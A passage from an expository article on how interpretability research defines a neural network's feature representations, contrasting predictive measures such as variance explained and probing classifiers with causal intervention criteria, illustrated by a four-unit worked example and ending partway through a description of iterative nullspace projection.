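# Defining how a neural network represents a feature: predictive and causal criteria

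## Features, activations and subspaces

In an artificial neural network, a feature representation is the part of the network's internal activity that stands for some property of the input. For instance, a network that processes English sentences might represent whether the subject is singular or plural. Interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, relies largely on claims about such representations. Researchers use these claims to describe what a network has learned and to monitor or alter what it does.

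The claim that part of a network's activity represents a property can rest on a predictive or a causal criterion. Under a predictive criterion, the activity represents the property if the two are statistically related, so that one helps to predict the other. Under a causal criterion, changing the activity must change the network's output in the way that a change in the property should. The two criteria can select different parts of the same network. Stating the difference exactly requires some terms, mostly from linear algebra.

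### Features as content and as vehicle

A feature is a property of the input, whether or not any network computes it. A function f can express the feature, with f(I) as its value for input I. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, give as examples whether the phrase "to be or not to be" occurs in a sentence, and whether exactly one of the first and third entries in a list of true-or-false values is true. Other features take numerical values, such as the number of characters so far on a line of text.

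Taken literally, this definition counts every function of the input as a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) hesitated to define features so broadly because "cat" and "car" look like features, while their sum looks like a mixture of features. They also considered limiting the term to properties that people can understand, but a network that predicts protein folding might pick up a chemical structure before any chemist does. They preferred to call a property a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to it, though they conceded that this is slightly circular. The broad definition is practical for studying what counts as representing a feature, because the researcher names f in advance and then asks whether, and where, the network represents it.

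Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that "feature" sometimes means a component inside the network, such as a neuron, and sometimes a property of the input, such as positive sentiment or the presence of the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. On a road sign that warns of a bend, the painted metal is the vehicle and the bend is the content. The distinction separates research on which contents a network learns to represent from research on which internal patterns carry them.

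Recent definitions differ on this point. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as a subspace of the network's internal states, and treat whether that subspace means anything as a question for further evidence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define it as a geometric structure among those states that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Both definitions describe vehicles, whereas f(I) is a content. Using "feature" only for the content and "feature representation" for the vehicle avoids confusing the two.

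### Activation vectors, subspaces and projection

A neural network computes in layers of units, also called neurons, and each unit takes a numerical value for each input. The activation vector, written h, lists the values of all the units in one layer for one input. If the layer has n units, h is a point in n-dimensional space. Large language models have thousands of units per layer and produce a separate vector for every token (a word or word fragment).

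A direction in this space is a line through the origin, made up of all multiples of some vector v. In a layer with four units, the vector (0, 0, 1, 0) gives the direction of the third unit alone, while (1, 1, 0, 0) gives a direction that involves the first two units equally. A subspace generalises this idea to a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat set through the origin, containing every sum of multiples of a few chosen vectors.

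Projection extracts the part of an activation vector that lies in a given subspace. The orthogonal projection of h, written Ph, is the point of the subspace closest to h. For a single direction v the formula is

Ph = ((v · h) / (v · v)) v,

where the dot product v · h multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. Take h = (2, 1) and v = (1, 1). Then v · h = 3 and v · v = 2, so the projection is (1.5, 1.5), and the remainder (0.5, −0.5) is perpendicular to v. Every activation vector splits in this way into Ph and h − Ph, and a researcher can alter one part while leaving the other exactly as it was. This is what gives a precise sense to talk of a "portion" of the activations.

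The split depends on the choice of origin and of distance measure. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues argue in *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (2026) that neither choice is arbitrary in language models, because each layer adds its output to a running total and the models rescale activation vectors by their Euclidean length. Researchers who care more about variation than absolute position usually subtract the average activation vector first, so that the origin represents the average input.

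### From single neurons to directions

In early work on image classifiers, researchers looked for features in individual units and found some units that responded to a colour or a vertical edge. But many units turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues give two reasons why features may not correspond to single units.

In some layers, the axes of the individual units are no more special than any other set of axes. If we applied an invertible linear transformation to the activation vectors and undid it in the next weights, every unit would have different values but the network would behave identically. A claim about what "unit 17" represents would then depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. The units' axes are special only where the network treats each unit separately, for example by setting all negative values to zero.

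The other reason is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones it can hold grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When each feature was absent from 90 per cent of inputs, the networks arranged all five as the corners of a pentagon, with some interference between them. Each unit then helps to represent several features. Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic units arise even though the features do not outnumber the units.

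These considerations lead to the linear representation hypothesis, according to which networks represent features as directions in activation space. In the version of Elhage and colleagues, the activation vector is approximately a sum,

h = x1 W1 + x2 W2 + …,

in which each W is the fixed direction of one feature and each x is the strength of that feature on the current input. The feature itself can be a complicated, nonlinear function of the input, since only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear. Part of the case for expecting such an arrangement is computational. A typical layer starts by taking weighted sums of the units before it, so it can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step.

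The linear representation hypothesis has spread quickly, but its meaning is not settled. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, five of them from before 2023. A strong version holds that every feature a network uses has a linear direction, and a weak version holds that some do. Only the strong version is easy to refute, because defenders of the weak one can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. Researchers also disagree about what "linear" means. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), it can mean that each feature has a one-dimensional direction or that representations add and scale as the features do, and a feature may meet the first condition without meeting the second.

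Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a particular network, layer, feature and set of inputs. The choice of feature can change the result, as researchers found with a model trained on records of the board game Othello. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a feature from activation vectors, to tell black stones from white, but the probes were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the probes instead classified the same stones as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Testing only for black and white could have led the researchers to conclude that the network held no linear representation of the board.

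### Representations that need more than one direction

Some features do not fit on a line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes at least two dimensions.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track the number of characters since the last line break. A linear regression on the activations after the first layer recovers this count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985). Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the activation vectors one layer later for each count from 1 to 150. These averages form a twisting curve, and capturing 95 per cent of their variance takes six dimensions. A single direction is therefore enough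 to read off the count, but no single direction captures most of the way the activations vary with it.

Curved cases like this are one reason to work with subspaces and not only directions. The six-dimensional subspace contains nearly all of the curve, but most points in that subspace are far from the curve and may never occur on ordinary text. Mackey and colleagues state a looser form of the hypothesis, in which the activation vector is a sum of ordinary directions and points on multidimensional shapes.

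### Intervention and the disputed requirement

The activations discussed so far occur when the network processes an input undisturbed. An intervention changes them. In the basic operation, as Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, the researcher replaces the activation vector at a chosen layer and lets the rest of the computation continue from there. Because the input and weights stay the same, the difference in output is an effect of the replacement.

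Interventions differ in what they replace h with. Steering adds a multiple of some direction to h. Another intervention removes the projection of h onto a subspace, which leaves h − Ph. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines an interchange intervention as fixing a variable to the value it would take on a different input. Applied to a subspace, this yields h − Ph + Ph′, where h′ is the activation vector for the other input. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar method in the line-breaking study. On a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, they subtracted the average activation for that character count and added the average for a different one. Making this swap only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

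In that case the network also uses the subspace that varies with the feature, and the two criteria agree. The definition of a subspace doesn't guarantee this agreement. Lampinen and colleagues define a feature representation as the portion of the activations that one can predict from the feature's value, and they state explicitly that this portion need not play a causal role in the network's behaviour. Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition, and Geiger and colleagues also connect what an internal state represents to its causal role. The dispute is over whether a network represents a feature in a part of its activations that varies reliably with the feature but that nothing later in the network uses.

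### A four-unit example

A network small enough to check by hand contains the cases that matter. Its inputs have two features, z and s. Each equals +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, and the two are independent, so knowing one is no help in guessing the other. The layer of interest has four units:

h1 = z, h2 = 3z, h3 = 0, h4 = s.

The rest of the network computes two outputs from this layer. The first is the sign of h1 + h3, and the second is the sign of h4. There are four equally common kinds of input.

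| z | s | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | + | + |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −1 | + | − |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 1 | − | + |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | −1 | − | − |

On every input, the first output matches z and the second matches s. Unit 1 varies with z and feeds the first output. Unit 2 equals 3z, but neither output depends on it. The first output depends on unit 3, but that unit is 0 on every input, so it carries no information. Its axis is a dormant direction, one that can affect the output but does not vary on natural inputs. Unit 4 is unrelated to z. The example includes it because a researcher who changes the layer to alter the first output will want to know whether the second has also changed.

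In trained networks, these roles seldom line up so neatly with single units. Rotating the activation vectors and adjusting the later weights to match could place the same roles on directions that each combine all four units. Both outputs would stay the same on every input, but no single unit would look like a copy or a dormant axis.

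## Defining a representation by what the feature predicts

Lampinen and colleagues define a feature's representation as the part of the activation vector that can be predicted from the feature's value. For example, if we know only that the subject of a sentence is plural, we can guess the activation vector somewhat better than if we knew nothing about the sentence.

### From a regression to a subspace

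In practice the guess comes from a linear regression. We first subtract the average over the dataset from every activation vector h. The regression then finds the matrix W that brings the predictions W f(I) as close as possible to the actual vectors, in the sense of making the average of ‖h − W f(I)‖² as small as it can be. (The double bars stand for Euclidean length.) The variance explained by the feature is then

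R² = 1 − (average of ‖h − W f(I)‖²) / (average of ‖h‖²).

The denominator is the total variance, the sum of the variances of all the units. The numerator is the residual variance, the variance that remains after we subtract the predictions. An R² of 0.4 means that the feature's value accounts for 40 per cent of the variance in the layer.

Lampinen and colleagues fitted W on one set of inputs and calculated R² on another, because a regression can also fit chance patterns in the data. R² cannot fall below zero on the inputs used for fitting, since W = 0 is always an option. It can be negative on new inputs, as it was for some features in their transformer experiments.

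The fitted matrix W also gives the subspace. If a single number codes the feature, W has one column, and all the predictions lie on a line. If the feature has two values, the best prediction for each value is its average activation vector, so the line runs along the difference between the two averages. If the feature has k values, we can give each value its own indicator, which is 1 when the feature has that value and 0 otherwise. The predictions are then k average vectors. Because we have subtracted the overall average, these vectors sum to zero when weighted by how often each value occurs, so they span at most k − 1 dimensions (and never more than the number of units). A three-valued feature, such as whether a sentence is positive, neutral or negative, can span a plane.

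The directions a regression finds depend as much on how the feature is coded as on the network. In the line-breaking study by Gurnee and colleagues, a regression on the character count as a plain number would find one direction. A regression with a separate indicator for each count from 1 to 150 could find up to 149, although the curve of average activations across counts lies almost entirely within six dimensions.

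The predicted part W f(I) also differs from the projection Ph onto the subspace that contains it. Other features, or noise, can move the activations within that subspace, so Ph may vary for reasons unrelated to f. R² counts only the predicted variation.

Lampinen and colleagues left causality out of the definition for a practical reason. They wanted to follow feature representations throughout training, and a causal definition would have required them to check at every stage that the network used what they had found. A regression needs only activations and feature values. They did test one trained network by intervention, and they did not argue that unused activity should count as a representation. In their follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues take a stricter view. They treat activity as a representation to the extent that one can reliably decode the expected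 content from it and that changing it changes behaviour in the expected way.

### Equal accuracy, unequal variance

Lampinen and colleagues used the measure to test whether a network represents features equally strongly when they play the same role in its computation. In their simplest experiment they trained a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next, on lists of 32 binary inputs (the paper's appendix gives 64). They trained it to output two features separately. The easy feature was a copy of one input, and the hard feature was the sum of four other inputs modulo 2, which is 1 when an odd number of the four are 1. The remaining inputs were noise. The two features were statistically independent, and once the network had computed them they played the same role, since each determined one output.

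In *Representation biases*, the trained network got both features right on every input in a held-out test set. But in its last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one only around 5 per cent.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to how these shares change during training. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but the variance explained by that feature kept growing long afterwards, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. Even before training, the easy feature explained more variance than the hard one. An untrained network passes its inputs through random weights, so its activations vary with simple properties of the input. Under the predictive definition, this variation already counts as a representation of the feature, although the network has not yet learned to use it.

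Learning order causes part of the imbalance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. Part of the remaining gap arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in different ways. For example, the exclusive or of X and Y is true when exactly one of them is true. A network could compute "at least one, but not both", or it could compute "X without Y" and "Y without X" separately and combine the results. Some of the activity in these intermediate steps varies in ways that the final answer does not predict, so a regression on the hard feature alone misses it.

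To include it, they replaced the hard feature in the regression with an indicator for every possible pattern of its relevant inputs. Four binary inputs have 16 patterns, and any function of the four inputs is a weighted sum of the 16 indicators. A large gap still remained when the network had learned both features together. When it had learned the hard feature first, the gap vanished, and in some cases it reversed slightly in favor of the hard inputs. The comparison favors the hard feature, since the 16 indicators can span up to 15 dimensions and the easy feature only one. It also requires knowing in advance which inputs matter, which is rarely possible in a language model.

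The variance a feature explains also depends on how often the feature occurs. In another experiment, the network learned two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in half of the inputs and the other in a tenth. Its outputs were perfectly accurate for all four, but the rare features explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty. Lampinen and colleagues point out that frequent features in effect receive more updates during training, so the network learns them earlier. Part of the difference also follows from how variance is calculated. If a feature is present in a proportion p of inputs and its mean difference has length d, it explains a variance of p(1 − p)d². With the same mean difference, a feature present in a tenth of the inputs explains 0.09d² and one present in half of them explains 0.25d². A rare feature can therefore explain less variance than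 a common one even if its presence moves the activations just as much.

The transformer experiments showed that the number of values a feature can take also matters. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to answer questions about sentences from a small English grammar. Just before the output, a noun's identity explained much more variance than whether it was singular or plural. They suggest this is because each possible answer has its own output. The result also fits the count of dimensions above, since a feature with many values can spread over many directions, whereas a two-valued feature has only one.

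None of this yields a rule for correcting the measure. For images of single objects, colour explained the most variance in convolutional networks without residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output). Colour was also the easiest of the three features these networks had learned. In networks with residual connections (ResNets), shape explained the most variance, although they too learned colour first and shape last. When the images contained other objects that the ResNets had to ignore, and the labels had only two values, colour and texture again explained more variance than shape.

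### Variance as a guide to importance

Many common methods treat high-variance signals as important. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and researchers often keep the first few and discard the rest. In the perceptron, the first two components preserved perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until Lampinen and colleagues kept at least four. A plot of the first two components would suggest that the network had learned only the easy feature. When they trained networks on additional easy features, the hard one moved to later and later components.

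Comparisons between networks can go wrong in the same way. Representational similarity analysis compares two networks by checking whether the same pairs of inputs produce similar activations in both. Lampinen and colleagues report in the follow-up that, by this test, a network computing both features looked very similar to one computing only the easy feature and very different from one computing only the hard feature. They suspect a related bias in sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large dictionary of directions. The autoencoders are trained to reconstruct the activations with a small squared error, and a low-variance feature contributes little to that error.

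The experiments show that a feature's small share of the variance does not imply a small role in the network's behaviour, but variance does have some effect on behaviour. When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the perceptron's activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature, provided that both features were good predictors. The perceptron's last hidden layer has 64 units but feeds only two outputs, each through one weighted sum, so at most two independent directions in that layer can affect the result. An analysis that ignored variance would wrongly treat the other 62 as equally important.

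A feature can even explain no variance and still matter. Suppose a layer contains a unit equal to the product zs, where z and s are the two independent features of the four-unit example. Because s is as likely to flip the sign as not, knowing z doesn't help predict the unit, and the regression on z gives an R² of zero. Yet a later layer that also receives s can multiply the unit by s and recover z exactly. The follow-up paper discusses a more extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer perform arbitrary calculations on encrypted data without decrypting them. The system's behaviour depends on the hidden values, but no straightforward analysis of its internal states would find them. Such schemes show that a system can use values hidden in this way, but they are too slow for many practical purposes and so give little reason to expect the same in a trained network.

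### The same computation in other coordinates

The four-unit network of the previous section shows that the variance a feature explains can differ from its role in the network's computation. The activations, h = (z, 3z, 0, s), have mean zero, and the units have variances of 1, 9, 0 and 1, for a total of 11. A regression on z predicts (z, 3z, 0, 0), so z explains 10/11 of the variance, or about 91 per cent. A regression on s predicts (0, 0, 0, s) and explains the other 1/11. Yet each output depends on its feature through a single unit with a variance of 1. Nine tenths of the variance that z explains comes from unit 2, which neither output depends on.

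We can now divide unit 2 by ten, so that it equals 0.3z, without changing any other weight. The total variance falls to 1 + 0.09 + 1 = 2.09, of which z explains 1.09, or about 52 per cent. We could instead multiply unit 4 by ten. The second output is the sign of unit 4, and 10s has the same sign as s, so behaviour again stays the same, but this time the ranking reverses.

| Change to the layer | Variance explained by z | Variance explained by s | Share of z | Share of s |
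|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Unit 2 divided by 10 | 1.09 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Unit 4 multiplied by 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

All three versions give the same outputs on all inputs. The shares differ because they depend on the units of measurement, much as the relative spread of people's heights and weights depends on whether one measures height in metres or centimetres.

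Cain (2026) states the general objection in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*. We can replace h with Dh, for any invertible matrix D, and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the change, as with the choice of axes for single units. Cain made such replacements in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activation vectors changed by 0.13 on average, and many inputs got different nearest neighbours.

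In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) considered variance explained as a way to compare two networks, by predicting the activations of one from those of the other. They found that invertible linear changes to the predictors do not affect the variance explained. In our setting the predictor is the feature, so we can code a plural subject as 1 or as 10 and get the same result. Changes to the predicted activations generally do affect it, except for rotations, reflections and a uniform rescaling of all directions.

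Trained networks allow many such changes. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) lists several for networks whose units set negative values to zero. We can multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. We can also add units with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, like unit 2. By adding enough of them, we could make a chosen feature explain almost any share of a layer. To illustrate this freedom, Braun and colleagues adjusted a digit classifier until its activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing any of its predicted labels on the training set.

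The same objection applies to the perceptron of Lampinen and colleagues. Its units shrink negative values instead of removing them, so they can be rescaled individually in the same way. A perceptron with the same behaviour could therefore have figures other than 50 and 5 per cent.

The objection applies more to the measure of strength than to the definition. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that if rewriting a network without changing its function changes a quantity, that quantity is a property of how the network is written, not of the model. But they also note that a mean difference requires no measure of length or angle. If h becomes Dh, the mean difference d becomes Dd, so the subspace transforms in the same way as the activations. In the example, the direction (1, 3, 0, 0) becomes (1, 0.3, 0, 0) when unit 2 shrinks, and the new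 direction is still the one in which the activations vary with z. So z has a one-dimensional feature representation under every invertible change of coordinates, but whether that representation is ten times as strong as that of s depends on the coordinates.

### How much freedom the coordinates have

A defender of variance explained can reply that the coordinates are less arbitrary in a transformer's residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs, which is where researchers most often look. Many language models rescale the residual stream with RMSNorm, which divides it by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Stretching a single direction would change the divisor and so disturb everything else. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) reports that one can still rotate the residual stream. *Signed-Permutation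 Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if the gains stay in place and differ enough between entries, the only rotations or reflections left are those that reorder the entries or flip their signs. Rotations and reflections preserve lengths, so they don't change variance explained.

This reply works for the residual stream but not for every part of a transformer. Yao and colleagues cite queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products determine how much one token draws on another. In the standard design, one can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and compensate in the keys, so shares of variance there are as arbitrary as in the four-unit network. The reply also covers only different ways of writing a single network. Two separately trained models could behave identically even though the same feature accounts for different shares of the variance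 in their residual streams.

Another reply is based on how networks are trained. Kornblith and colleagues point out that gradient descent, the usual training method, is sensitive to scale, and that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components. Braun and colleagues offer a possible reason. They proved that, in networks with two linear layers, the training data determine the hidden activations of the solutions least disturbed by random noise in the weights, up to rotation and reflection. These solutions have no unread units with variance of their own, because such units would make the activations larger without helping the output. Requiring resistance to input noise or good performance on new data did not narrow the solutions in this way. When Braun and colleagues rescaled units in digit classifiers or added unread ones, accuracy fell faster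 as they added noise to the weights.

If training favours solutions of this kind, the scale of a feature partly reflects how the network learned, which is consistent with the effects of learning order and prevalence. But scale does not measure how much the output depends on the feature, as the perceptron's two equally accurate outputs show.

A third option is to choose the coordinates by convention. Cain discusses whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. In the four-unit network, the activations vary along only two directions, one for each feature. After whitening, z and s would each explain half of the variance, whatever the scale of units 2 and 4. The drawback is that noisy directions then count as much as any other. If the activations varied in all 64 dimensions of a whitened layer, a two-valued feature could explain at most 1/64 of the variance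 (about 1.6 per cent), even if the network computed nothing else.

### Correlated features and the encoding probe

Lampinen and colleagues built their datasets so that the features were independent. They acknowledge that the measure could otherwise count the same variance twice, once for each of two correlated features. Most features are correlated in ordinary language. For example, the word "table" is usually a noun, so activations that vary with word identity will also vary with grammatical category.

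Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this with an encoding probe. Like the regression of Lampinen and colleagues, it predicts activations from features, but it uses many features at once. The researcher fits the regression with all the features, records the unexplained variance, 1 − R², and then refits the regression without one feature. The increase in unexplained variance measures what that feature adds to the prediction beyond the others.

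Suppose that z and s agree on 90 per cent of inputs in the four-unit network, which gives them a correlation of 0.8. On its own, s now explains about 67 per cent of the variance, mostly because it helps to predict units 1 and 2. A regression on both features explains all of the variance. Leaving out s leaves only 3 per cent unexplained, whereas leaving out z leaves 33 per cent. The encoding probe therefore shows that most of the apparent contribution of s comes from its correlation with z. The remaining 64 per cent of the variance is common to the two features, and the method assigns it to neither.

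Shen and colleagues applied the encoding probe to BERT, a language model, and to several versions of the speech model wav2vec2. In both BERT and the speech models, word identity and grammatical properties each made a contribution that the other could not replace. In a version of wav2vec2 further trained to recognise speakers, leaving out the speaker's identity raised the unexplained variance in the top layers to nearly 100 per cent. Leaving out the speech sounds hardly changed it, although a classifier could still identify the sounds from those layers with better than baseline accuracy. A classifier can therefore detect a feature in activations even when the feature adds little to predicting them.

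Comparisons between different features require more caution because the result depends on how many numbers describe each feature. Shen and colleagues described words with 100 numbers and acoustic properties with 25. When they cut the description of words to 25 numbers, its contribution in wav2vec2 fell to about 57 per cent of the original figure, and with ten numbers to 29 per cent. They consider comparisons of the same feature across models more reliable.

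They also state that the encoding probe is observational and cannot establish what role a feature plays in the model's computation. The probe measures shares of variance, so its results also depend on the choice of coordinates. In the example with correlated features, dividing the unread unit 2 by ten changes the contribution of z from 33 to 19 per cent and that of s from 3 to 17 per cent, without changing either output.

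## Defining a representation by what can be decoded or erased

The regressions in the previous section predict a network's activations from a feature, but most research on feature representations does the reverse. Researchers train a probe to predict the feature from the activations, and say the network represents the feature wherever the probe succeeds. Under a stricter definition, the feature is represented by a subspace that holds all the information about it, so no probe can predict the feature once that subspace is removed.

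### Reading a feature with a probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the standard procedure. Researchers run a trained network on inputs whose feature values they know and record the activation vector h at some layer for each input. Keeping the network's weights fixed, they train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the feature's value from h, and then test it on new inputs. The simplest probe is linear. For a feature with two values, it computes w · h + b, where w is a weight vector and b is a number, and predicts one value if the result is positive and the other if it is negative.

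Probe accuracy escapes the objection that variance explained depends on the choice of coordinates. If an invertible matrix D turns h into Dh, a linear probe can undo the change in its own weights and give the same answers. In the four-unit network, where h = (z, 3z, 0, s), a linear probe reads both z and s perfectly, and dividing unit 2 by ten makes no difference. (Some dependence on the coordinates returns if researchers penalise large weights when they train the probe, as they often do.)

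But probes with different directions can all be perfectly accurate. A probe with weights a, b and c on the first three units computes (a + 3b)z, so its output equals z whenever a + 3b = 1. It could use only unit 1, which determines the first output, or only unit 2, which affects neither output. It could put any weight on unit 3, which is always 0.

### Which probes to allow

Whether a probe can read a feature depends on the kind of probe. In the previous section's example, a layer contains s and the product zs. A linear probe trained on this layer with the usual losses gives the two values of z equal probability on every input, but a probe that can multiply the two units recovers z.

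Allowing every possible probe does not solve the problem. An unrestricted probe can use all the mutual information between the activations and the feature, which is the number of bits by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the feature. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that replacing each sentence's activations with a unique serial number would preserve all of this information, although the serial number is far less useful. A layer also cannot have more information about a feature than the input does, because the network computes the layer from the input. By this measure, the raw pixels of a photograph represent the presence of a cat at least as well as any later layer.

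Hewitt and colleagues therefore measure the information that a chosen family V of probes can use. Let g(f(I) | h) be the probability that a probe g gives to the feature's true value after seeing h. The remaining uncertainty is

H_V(f | h) = the lowest average of −log g(f(I) | h) that any probe g in V can achieve,

and the usable information is H_V(f) − H_V(f | h), where H_V(f) is the uncertainty of the best probe that sees no activations. With V as the set of all functions, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, a layer can have more usable information than the input, because the network has done some of the work of extracting the feature.

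Researchers disagree about which family of probes to choose. Belinkov reports that *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) favours the most complex probe, because it gives the best estimate of the mutual information. Hewitt and colleagues reply that estimating mutual information is not the purpose of probing. They treat the family as a hypothesis about the form in which the network holds the feature. On this view, the claim "the network represents z" is incomplete until it names a family, as in "the network represents z for linear probes".

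### Control tasks and baselines

A flexible probe may succeed mainly because it has learned the task itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label words by part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can't infer these tags from English grammar, so it has to identify each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

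| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is hardly more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but it memorises random tags far better. Its accuracy on real tags is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units removes much of its capacity to memorise and barely reduces its accuracy on real tags.

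Comparing trained layers with untrained ones helps to show what training contributes. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's initial word vectors through untrained layers, and a linear probe on the output reached 96.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 96.6 per cent for the second trained layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained layers and 31.4 for the second trained layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the untrained layers depended more on recognising individual words.

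Subtracting a baseline's score from a layer's can mislead if the two contain different information about the feature. Hewitt and colleagues instead train one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and layer together, then subtract the first probe's score from the second's. This is the decoding counterpart of refitting the encoding probe without one feature. In ELMo, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The combined method gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline was in information already available in the initial word vectors.

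Control tasks also have problems. Pimentel and colleagues object that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one tag in the control task, which makes the control an unrealistic memorisation exercise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that works by prompting the language model, and which scored 74.48 per cent on random tags. By the selectivity measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests ranked it the most selective. The paper questions whether success on random tags comes only from the probe, since the activations may themselves contain what the probe needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels, which directly penalises a complicated probe.

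The most informative control for a probe depends on what else could explain its success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes are compared with this control by AUROC, the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, where chance is 0.5. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.28 for the language model LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

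Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but the network may still not use it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. Belinkov concludes that probes are best suited to relative claims about how easily one can extract a property. A failed probe shows only that the kinds of probe the researchers tried could not extract the property.

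### A computation on encrypted values

Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data, is a hard case for any definition based on decoding. As Lampinen and colleagues explain, each step of the calculation turns encrypted values into new encrypted values. Decrypting them at any step would give the values found at that step of the same calculation on unencrypted data.

A system that calculates in this way represents none of the values it computes with if representation requires a simple probe to succeed, but all of them if the probe can contain the secret key and the whole decryption procedure. Probes this powerful can also extract structure from a code that assigns an arbitrary label to every input, so we learn little from their success about how the system is organised.

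A possible compromise is to allow any probe that the rest of the system could implement. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) reason similarly about erasure in *LEACE*: if no probe in a sufficiently expressive class can predict a feature, the network cannot use it either. This compromise works if the system decrypts its own result at the end, because the allowed probes then include decryption. If someone else holds the key, the allowed probes would still find nothing.

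### Removing every linear trace

Under the erasure-based definition, a subspace is complete for a feature if, once we remove it from the activations, no probe in a stated class can predict the feature better than a constant guess. Researchers then say that the remaining activations guard the feature against that class.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, to guard a feature against linear probes. It works as follows:

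1. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors perpendicular to its weights. The classifier now gives the same answer for every input.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and remove its direction too.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common value.

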